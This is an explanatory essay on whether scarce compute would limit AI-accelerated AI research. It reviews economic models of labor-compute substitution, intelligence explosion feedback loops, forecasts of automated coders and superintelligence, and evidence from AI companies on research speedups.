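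The growth factors from Genewein and colleagues show roughly how much faster algorithms would have to improve to make up for scarce compute. Chips, spending and algorithms together multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3. If physical compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve 11.25-fold a year to maintain that growth, which is 2.2 times the current rate on a logarithmic scale. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing, algorithms would have to improve 4.5-fold a year, or 1.4 times the current rate on the same scale.

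### Davidson's feedback loop

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson made a forecast that included AI's contribution to research. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. By "readily" he meant that organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. His best guess was that the more capable system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

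He based this guess on several weak comparisons. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he thought two more jumps of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Differences in brain size among people and animals suggested a factor closer to 100.

His simulation repeats four steps:

1. Multiply software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
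2. Use this to work out what share of tasks AI can do.
3. Add the AI labor to human labor in software research, hardware research and the wider economy.
4. Calculate how much software, chips and spending grow as a result, then return to step 1.

If AI automates half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles. Output rises further if the AIs far outnumber the people they replaced, but the tasks people still do limit the increase. Davidson's best guess is that the total gain is at most eightfold. If AI automates 75% of tasks, the gain is between fourfold and about 60-fold.

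In his best-guess scenario, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without help from AI and about five with it. When he varied the inputs, the median was about three years. AI help also accounts for about six years of the difference between his AGI date and the later one in Bio Anchors.

These results don't show what would happen if hardware stood still, because the AIs in Davidson's model also design better chips and enlarge the economy that pays for them. But one of his estimates helps answer that question. He found that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research led to about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, though he called some of the spending data shaky.

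Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then produce 1.25 further doublings in efficiency. Progress speeds up because each doubling leads to more than one further doubling. If it led to less than one, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

This reasoning assumes that research depends only on researchers. Davidson's model also includes compute for experiments, and he acknowledged that limited experimental compute could hold back software progress.

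### What ten times the labor buys

The effect of a shortage of experimental compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if their elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one.

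Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula from economics. If labor and compute have equal weight, it is

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

K is research compute, L is labor and σ is the elasticity. When σ is one, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table starts with one unit of each input and increases only the labor.

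| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, making up for a complete halt in compute growth would take 2.2 times the effort, and making up for chips that had stopped improving would take 1.4 times. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is one or more, ten times the labor would at first make up for the complete halt. At 0.5, no amount of labor could do that, but ten times the labor would still make up for chips that had stopped improving.

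The limit also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of one tenth, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 would be ten instead of two. But compute's weight is probably larger than that. The weights in this example correspond to shares of spending, and by one estimate, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the limit is 1.5.

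Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, mainly because AGI would raise software research effort more than tenfold when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the labor produced ten times the effort, efficiency would double about every five weeks. If compute stayed fixed, with equal weights on labor and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, efficiency would double about every six and a half months.

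How easily labor can replace compute also determines whether the acceleration can last. With an elasticity of one and equal weights, doubling the labor raises research effort by only half a doubling. Davidson's 1.25 then falls to about 0.63, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. With an elasticity below one, extra labor eventually adds almost nothing, and progress could keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one sufficiently easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible because it would imply that a constant number of human researchers could also set off an intelligence explosion.

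### Two estimates from the same companies

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

They did this in two ways. One version uses raw compute as the input to research. The other uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, which they calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. The table shows their main estimates and some of their checks.

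| Data used | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All observations, different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The raw version suggests that labor can easily replace compute, while the frontier version suggests that labor can hardly replace it.

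The two versions disagree because the price of raw compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models use 1,000 times as much, a full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. If the relevant price is that of raw compute, they were switching to the cheaper input, which makes compute and labor substitutes. If it is the price of an experiment, companies kept buying experiments as they got more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

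The frontier version seems closer to how AI companies work, since methods that suit a small model may not suit a large one, but its data is worse. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much research compute each company used, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Dividing research compute by training compute then gives the same number of frontier experiments for every company in every year. They warn that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is weak evidence.

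The raw version's result is also less certain than its main estimate suggests. The elasticity falls to 0.89, below one, when compute prices are calculated differently. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below one too. The data cover only four companies, which is too few to settle the question, and end before AI systems did much of the research.

### Whether good ideas need large experiments

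Those who expect a bottleneck argue that someone eventually has to test each idea, and that larger models require larger tests. If the best improvements work only at large scale, as the study of the transformer's efficiency gains suggests, small experiments may not reveal them. Even a good algorithm may then be of little use until developers have enough compute to train with it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. If automated researchers design an algorithm suited to a training run 100 times larger than current hardware allows, most of its benefit will not come until better hardware is available. They also suggest a reason to doubt this case, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large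 runs because compute was growing and they were looking for such methods. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for improvements that work at the existing scale and find plenty.

Those who expect software-only acceleration argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and learn from smaller models. If a company can predict what will happen at full scale from models a thousandth of the size, it can run 1,000 times as many experiments with the same compute. But a fixed advantage like this would only raise the limit on progress. To remove the limit, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

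Whether automated research could make up for scarce compute depends largely on the kind of improvement. Checking whether a program runs faster takes little compute, so AI can find such gains without large training runs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Testing a new network design takes far more compute. Some of the gains that are easy to test are also limited, because chip utilization can't rise above 100%.

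If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest will soon become the bottleneck. For example, if two steps of training use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one of them far more efficient, the total compute needed falls by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think growth spurts are more likely than a steady acceleration.

Human labor could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better AI lets the same chips do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share shrinks slowly, adding more copies of the AI won't help much. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of chips might still prevent an acceleration even if AI could replace every human researcher.

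### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also models how AI speeds up AI research. The model's main early milestone, well short of human-level AI, is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In later stages of the model, AI takes over research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running, and then sets off an intelligence explosion. Research taste matters to the dispute over compute because better judgment gets more out of each experiment.

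The forecasters use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Slower growth in physical compute delays the milestone unless better algorithms compensate. For example, if the requirement were 100 times today's effective compute, reaching it would take 1.9 years at the growth rate of 11.25-fold a year. If physical compute stopped growing today and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would take 4.2 years. If AI also compressed two years of algorithmic progress into one, a ninefold improvement each year, it would take 2.1 years.

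But that help has to come before the Automated Coder exists, when AI can do only part of the work. A compute shortage is therefore harder to overcome before that milestone than after it.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update. The medians are for a world in which AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns. If the medians are roughly right, a compute slowdown that began in 2029 would come too late to delay the Automated Coder, though it could still slow later progress.

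### When hardware delays human-level AI and when it delays what follows

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, distinguishes how fast AI progresses from whether that progress sustains itself. He defines a "reproduction number" as the ratio of how much each improvement in AI's research ability raises later research productivity to how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements build on one another when this number is above one, and their effects fade when it is below one.

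More compute can make research faster without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress is not evidence that AI is sustaining its own improvement. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast improvements can build on one another. With a reproduction number of two and a cycle of six months, the effect of an extra improvement can double at most once every six months, however much research goes on in the meantime.

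Burtsev then asks whether there will be enough hardware to run the software. His second ratio is the compute available when the software for human-level AI is ready, divided by the compute that human-level AI requires. In his scenario, modest self-reinforcing progress makes that software ready in about 13 years, and the software for superintelligence follows about 12 years later. He assumes that superintelligence requires 100 times as much compute as human-level AI and that the available compute grows by about 28% a year.

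He considers ratios of 8, 2 and 0.75. The delays in the table follow from his assumptions.

| Available compute divided by required compute | Delay to human-level AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None |
| 2 | None | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

With a ratio of 2, there is twice as much hardware as human-level AI needs, so hardware doesn't delay its arrival. But compute still has to grow 50-fold before anyone can run superintelligence. At 28% a year, that growth takes 15.6 years, while developing the software takes only 11.8. With a ratio of 0.75, the hardware shortage delays human-level AI too.

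All these numbers are illustrative, and the assumed growth in compute is slow by recent standards. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have since 2024, the longest delay to human-level AI would shrink to about four months, and superintelligence wouldn't be delayed at all. In this model, hardware causes long delays only if compute growth slows sharply.

The calculation also assumes that a hardware shortage limits only which systems people can run, while the research behind them continues at full speed. Burtsev acknowledges that compute can also affect research. An AI system that nobody has the chips to run can't do research, so a ratio below one would probably slow software progress too, making the delays in the last row too short.

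### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress could already sustain itself without more people or hardware. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, so this is not an entirely independent check on their earlier work. The estimate works like this:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so each tripling of efficiency has taken a tripling of effort.
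2. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points.
3. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points have to roughly triple research effort again. Each point therefore has to add about 15%.

One estimate of how much each point adds to productivity comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Studies from around that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have taken a gain of more than ninefold.

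Even the 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their own work is only one input to research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

But the average may hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to, and they don't rule out self-sustaining progress in the near future.

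The threshold also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. They assume threefold progress a year but also list an estimate of tenfold. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster since AI agents began to be used for it, which would push the threshold back up. The finding that progress isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore plausible but far from certain.

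Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Its staff may have overestimated the fourfold gain, but a compute bottleneck could produce the same result. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, quadrupling labor alone multiplies research effort by only 1.6.

There is little outside evidence. Epoch AI studied contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long they would have taken an engineer without AI. The results suggest that AI speeds up the work but don't prove it, because nobody observed the same work being done without AI. In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%.

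AI companies have the best data on how much AI speeds up their research, but Sarma and colleagues point out that competition may make each of them reluctant to publish it alone. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that give teams random amounts of labor and compute. Since these would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Asking about twice the researchers might not help much, because few managers could distinguish the gains implied by high and low elasticities of substitution between labor and compute. If labor and compute have equal weights, doubling labor raises research effort 1.47-fold at an elasticity of 2.58 and 1.33-fold at 0.5. Asking about ten times as many researchers would work better, because the gains would be 4.6-fold and 1.8-fold.
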